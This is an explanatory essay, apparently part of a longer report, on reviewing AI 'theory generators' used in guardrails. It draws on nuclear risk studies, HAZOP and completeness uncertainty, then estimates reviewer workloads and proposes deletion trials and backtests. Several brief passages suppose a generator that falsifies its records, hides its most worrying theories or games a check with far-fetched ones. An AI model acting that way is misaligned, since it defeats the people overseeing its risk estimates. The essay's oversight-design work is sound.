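Today outside experts review a reactor's risk model before its owner uses it to support a request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor. The NRC's reviewers can then concentrate on key assumptions and the problems the outside experts found, without examining the whole model again. Reviewers of a theory generator would probably have to divide the work similarly.

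### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC began the first full analysis of this kind, which appeared in 1975 as the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). More than 50 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Robert Budnitz, a nuclear safety expert who later helped review it, said the goal was to identify every accident sequence that mattered and work out how likely each one was. The study compared the risk from reactors with those from earthquakes, hurricanes and air crashes. When the AEC's chairman presented the first estimates to Congress, she compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice.

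Seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis spent a year examining the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed its method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100. The group thought its stated margin of error, a factor of 5, was too narrow.

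The group said that no set of fault trees can be mathematically complete. It said analysts should instead try to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out adds little risk. It counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the total risk.

By that standard the study had done fairly well, because in three years nobody had found a new sequence that large. The operating record of several hundred reactor-years also put an upper limit on the rate of core melts from all causes, listed or not. That limit was less than 100 times the study's estimate. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, another member, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be confident that the true risk was far below the limit.

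The group's complaint about the writing applies equally to readable theories. The study consisted of diagrams, tables and ordinary prose, and a trained person could read any one page. But the group called it inscrutable and found it very difficult to follow any calculation from beginning to end. This had made the study hard for outside experts to review.

Industry experts were less worried about the study's risk estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the power industry's research institute, argues that the study most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of 4. But in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

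### Whether the study foresaw Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve correctly opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for hours, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed.

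The Reactor Safety Study had foreseen part of this. It found that small leaks were a more important cause of core damage than the large pipe breaks that earlier safety work had concentrated on. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't adequately reflect this finding. The study also predicted that the containment building would hold in such an accident, and the melted fuel did not escape. But Bartel explains that the study's analysis of a similar reactor included no sequence in which operators misread a meter and switched off the pumps they needed.

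Whether the accident was on the list therefore depends on how much detail a match requires. The list included "a small leak damages the core" but not the actual sequence of events. The ACRS, a committee of independent experts that advises the NRC, faced the same problem when a congressman asked how probable two earlier reactor incidents would have been according to the study. It replied that the probability of a sequence of events is ill-defined in retrospect. Anyone who scores a theory generator against past accidents should decide what counts as a match before looking at its list.

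Budnitz said in 2015, 40 years after the study, that it had missed no important accident sequences. This is the best evidence for readable lists, especially as Budnitz had belonged to the group that criticised the study. It suggests that a large team with three years can list nearly everything that matters about a machine that people designed. But the study covered only faults that began inside a plant running at full power. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima. Foreseeing that kind of accident required no new idea, and the NRC had analysed the risks from earthquakes and floods in 1990.

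### Known and unknown omissions

The NRC calls doubt about what a risk model leaves out completeness uncertainty. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), last revised in March 2017, explains how to handle it. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is an analysis like the Reactor Safety Study.)

The NRC distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes because they lack the resources to model them, or the effects of ageing because experts disagree about how to model them. They can then extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the omitted risk is small. For example, an engineer who has left worn joints out of the calculation might find that at most 0.5% of mains have one. Even if every such main burst, the omission would add no more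 than half a percentage point to the share of mains expected to burst.

A bounding analysis can't cover an unknown omission, because analysts can't make assumptions about something they haven't identified. For such omissions, the NRC relies on other methods, such as safety margins, and its guidance also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action. These methods don't identify a missing theory, but they can limit the damage if there is one. An engineer who restarts the pump at half the usual pressure reduces the danger from a crack, rust and causes nobody has thought of.

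Monitoring can also give an upper limit for the risk from unlisted causes. If 1,000 similar restarts have gone safely, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a burst from any cause is below about 0.3% per restart. That limit applies only to restarts under the same conditions, and it takes a long time to establish for rare accidents. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues warn in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation can't show that an installation is free of rare design faults. By the same calculation, fifteen years without an accident is compatible with a risk as high as 18% a year.

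### Guide words

Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find hazards without relying on someone happening to think of them. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes it as probably the most widely used method of its kind in the process industry. A team goes through a plant's diagrams line by line and applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each part. At the waterworks, applying "less" to the pressure in the main would lead the team to ask what could lower it and what might happen next.

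Applying seven guide words to two quantities, pressure and flow, in a network with 400 sections of pipe produces 5,600 questions about possible deviations, and a program could check that the team had considered every one. But there is no such list of the possible causes of each deviation. Rushton and colleagues note that a team may consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise its cause. The same hazard often comes up under several questions, which gives the team another chance to notice it but also makes the work tedious.

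In a survey of ten offshore operating companies, some recorded only the points that required action, while others made an entry for every guide word, even when the team found no hazard. An auditor who sees only the action points can't tell whether the team asked about low pressure and found nothing or never asked. A theory generator should therefore record every question it considered, including those that revealed no problem, although a dishonest generator could falsify the record.

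In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) estimated how much such methods find. They collected descriptions of 69 incidents, 51 of them from seven Finnish plants, and judged which contributing causes engineers would have identified beforehand with HAZOP and three other methods.

| Type of contributing cause | Share the methods would have identified |
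|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All types | 55% |

These judgements suggest that careful engineers with a systematic procedure miss nearly half the causes of real incidents, though the judgements were made with hindsight and don't show how HAZOP would have done by itself. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken diagnoses of a plant's condition were the hardest to identify. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance problem disabled the backup pumps and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor.

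*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas's 1985 dissertation, compared the results of independent HAZOP studies of the same plant. It traced many of the omissions to the way teams search, which is more like following rules of thumb than running an algorithm.

### How much a reviewer can read

A HAZOP team studies one plant, whereas a theory generator may produce a new list for every query. Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how long the lists might be. It reads up to 100 research papers and proposes theories in ordinary language or equations. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) report running 100 queries in each of four settings and obtaining 2,856 theories, an average of about seven per query per setting.

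Suppose a guardrail handles 1,000 queries a day, each with seven theories, and a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day. The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how long it takes to check a theory.

| Minutes per theory | Time per query | Reviewers for every query | Reviewers for 1% of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 minutes | 39 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 389 | 4 |
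| 120 | 14 hours | 2,333 | 23 |

Two minutes is enough to read a short theory but hardly enough to compare it with the evidence. The table also includes no time for finding missing theories. If each reviewer first spent half an hour listing their own theories, the figure would rise from 389 to 472.

Reviewing 1% of queries is feasible, but someone has to choose which ones. It would be better to choose some at random and others by how much damage the action could do if the risk estimate were wrong. If queries were chosen for having the highest estimated risk, one whose theory left out the cracked main might never reach a reviewer, because the omission also lowers the estimate.

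Software companies already have more AI output to review than their staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

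| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. A company that asked its engineers to approve seven theories for every action could expect a similar result.

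Quality did not obviously fall with fewer comments, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The measure is also less reassuring for lists of theories, because faulty code often fails visibly soon after someone uses it, while a list that omits the cracked main looks fine until the main bursts.

Good writing may make the reviewers' job harder. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that academic reviewers used to treat a clear and thorough description as a sign of careful work, which was reasonable when writing well took effort. Competent prose now takes almost no effort to produce with AI, so the paper recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. Similarly, if a generator produces seven well-explained theories about a pump, the clear explanations are not evidence that it searched widely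 for others.

Adding reviewers helps because people notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in Nature-family journals and found that two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped on only 3.4% of their points, while AI reviewers overlapped with one another much more. A single human reviewer therefore probably misses most of what others would raise.

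### Checklists and required dangers

Some checks take much less of a reviewer's time. Engineers could write a checklist of known faults once and require the generator to include each fault or give a reason for ruling it out. Software could then check every list, and people would read only the disputed reasons. This would have caught the missing crack, but a checklist can't catch a theory nobody has thought of. Guide words are slightly more likely to help there, since a question such as "what else could lower the pressure?" may give someone a new idea.

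Engineers could also require the generator to supply the most probable theory it can find under which the action causes harm. The search would then start from the harm, which is the main strength of a fault tree. The generator at the waterworks only had to explain the drops in pressure. If it had also had to explain how a restart could burst the main, it would have been much more likely to produce a theory that included a weak pipe.

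A generator could meet this requirement with a far-fetched theory, such as that a meteor is about to hit the main. The estimator would give the theory a negligible probability, and the guardrail would allow the restart. To discourage this, engineers could take a sample of cases and search for a more probable dangerous theory themselves, or have a second generator do it. If they found that a crack was thousands of times as probable as the meteor, they would know that the first generator had searched badly or withheld a theory.

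If each theory takes 20 minutes to read, reading one dangerous theory per query instead of seven ordinary ones would cut the number of reviewers needed from 389 to 56. This check might even produce a theory that no person has conceived and that the generator had no reason to look for before, but only if the generator can construct it. If a generator has learned to hide its most worrying theories, people can detect this only by finding one of those theories some other way.

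### Trials with a theory removed

Nobody can tell how reliable a reviewer's approval is without knowing how often reviewers notice omissions. Engineers could measure this by taking lists of theories for past faults with known causes, deleting the correct theory from some of them, and asking reviewers whether anything is missing. The car fault-tree experiment used a similar method, but a new trial could use the company's own reviewers and the kinds of theories they normally see.

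Some lists should remain intact to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose reviewers notice 15 of 50 deletions, or 30%, and wrongly report a gap in 10% of the intact lists. If the chance of a serious omission was 15% before the review, it is still about 12% after a reviewer finds nothing wrong. If reviewers had noticed 80% of the deletions, that chance would fall to about 4%. With only 50 deletions, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%.

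The same trial could test whether a readable format helps people notice gaps. Engineers could delete a theory and give the rest to one group of reviewers as sentences, to a second as causal graphs and to a third as computer code. If all three groups noticed the deletion equally rarely, the format would make little difference to whether reviewers spot omissions, even if it helped them understand the theories they could see.

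Engineers could also run these trials during everyday work. The reviewer would see a shortened list while the estimator kept the full one, so the guardrail would still block a dangerous restart. Telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed would give them feedback they seldom get in ordinary work. But these trials can only leave out theories that somebody already knows. Reviewers would probably do worse at noticing that a theory is missing if nobody has thought of it yet, so their score is best treated as an upper limit.

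### Testing a generator against later papers

A backtest gives a generator only the information available before some date and compares its theories with what people learned afterwards. Jansen and colleagues backtested Theorizer, which drew on research up to June 2025. A language model then searched papers from the next six months for results that supported or contradicted the theories' predictions. The backtest compared 2,983 laws, the individual claims that make up the theories, with 4,554 papers.

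They ran the system both with and without access to research papers, and asked for either accurate theories or novel ones.

| Aim and source | Laws that a later paper tested | Average support for tested laws |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from the model's memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accurate, from research papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novel, from the model's memory | 4% | 34% |
| Novel, from research papers | 16% | 61% |

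When the system aimed for accuracy, later results usually supported its laws, but the figures don't show what it left out. Jansen and colleagues label the middle column "recall", by which they mean the share of the system's own laws that somebody happened to test. The word often means the share of correct answers a system finds. A generator that proposed a single safe law could score 100% in both columns.

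Another of their results does bear on omissions. They repeatedly submitted the same query and checked how often the laws duplicated one another. Working from memory, the system soon produced almost nothing new. Yet when they compared laws from memory with 40 theories based on research papers, about 32% still had no match. Each version therefore left out things that the other could propose. An auditor who had seen only the laws from memory might have taken the repetition as a sign that the list was nearly complete.

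An auditor would have to run the backtest in reverse to measure omissions, starting with the later discoveries. They could choose 200 findings from after the cut-off date and count how many the generator's theories had allowed for. If 60 of the 200 had no matching theory, the generator would have missed 30%. Suokas and Pyy used the same approach when they started with real incidents and asked which causes the engineers' methods would have found.

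This test can reveal that the generator left out a theory nobody had thought of when it wrote its list, but only after someone has thought of the theory. That is too late for decisions people made in the meantime, but the result could still help engineers set the reserve for unlisted theories.

The later findings must also be absent from the generator's training data. Jansen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, and supplied the more recent papers themselves. An auditor testing a newer model has fewer later papers to use, and those papers may contain little evidence about the most original theories. Within six months, researchers had tested only 4% to 16% of the laws that Theorizer generated with novelty as the objective. Waiting several years would provide more tests, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the generator.
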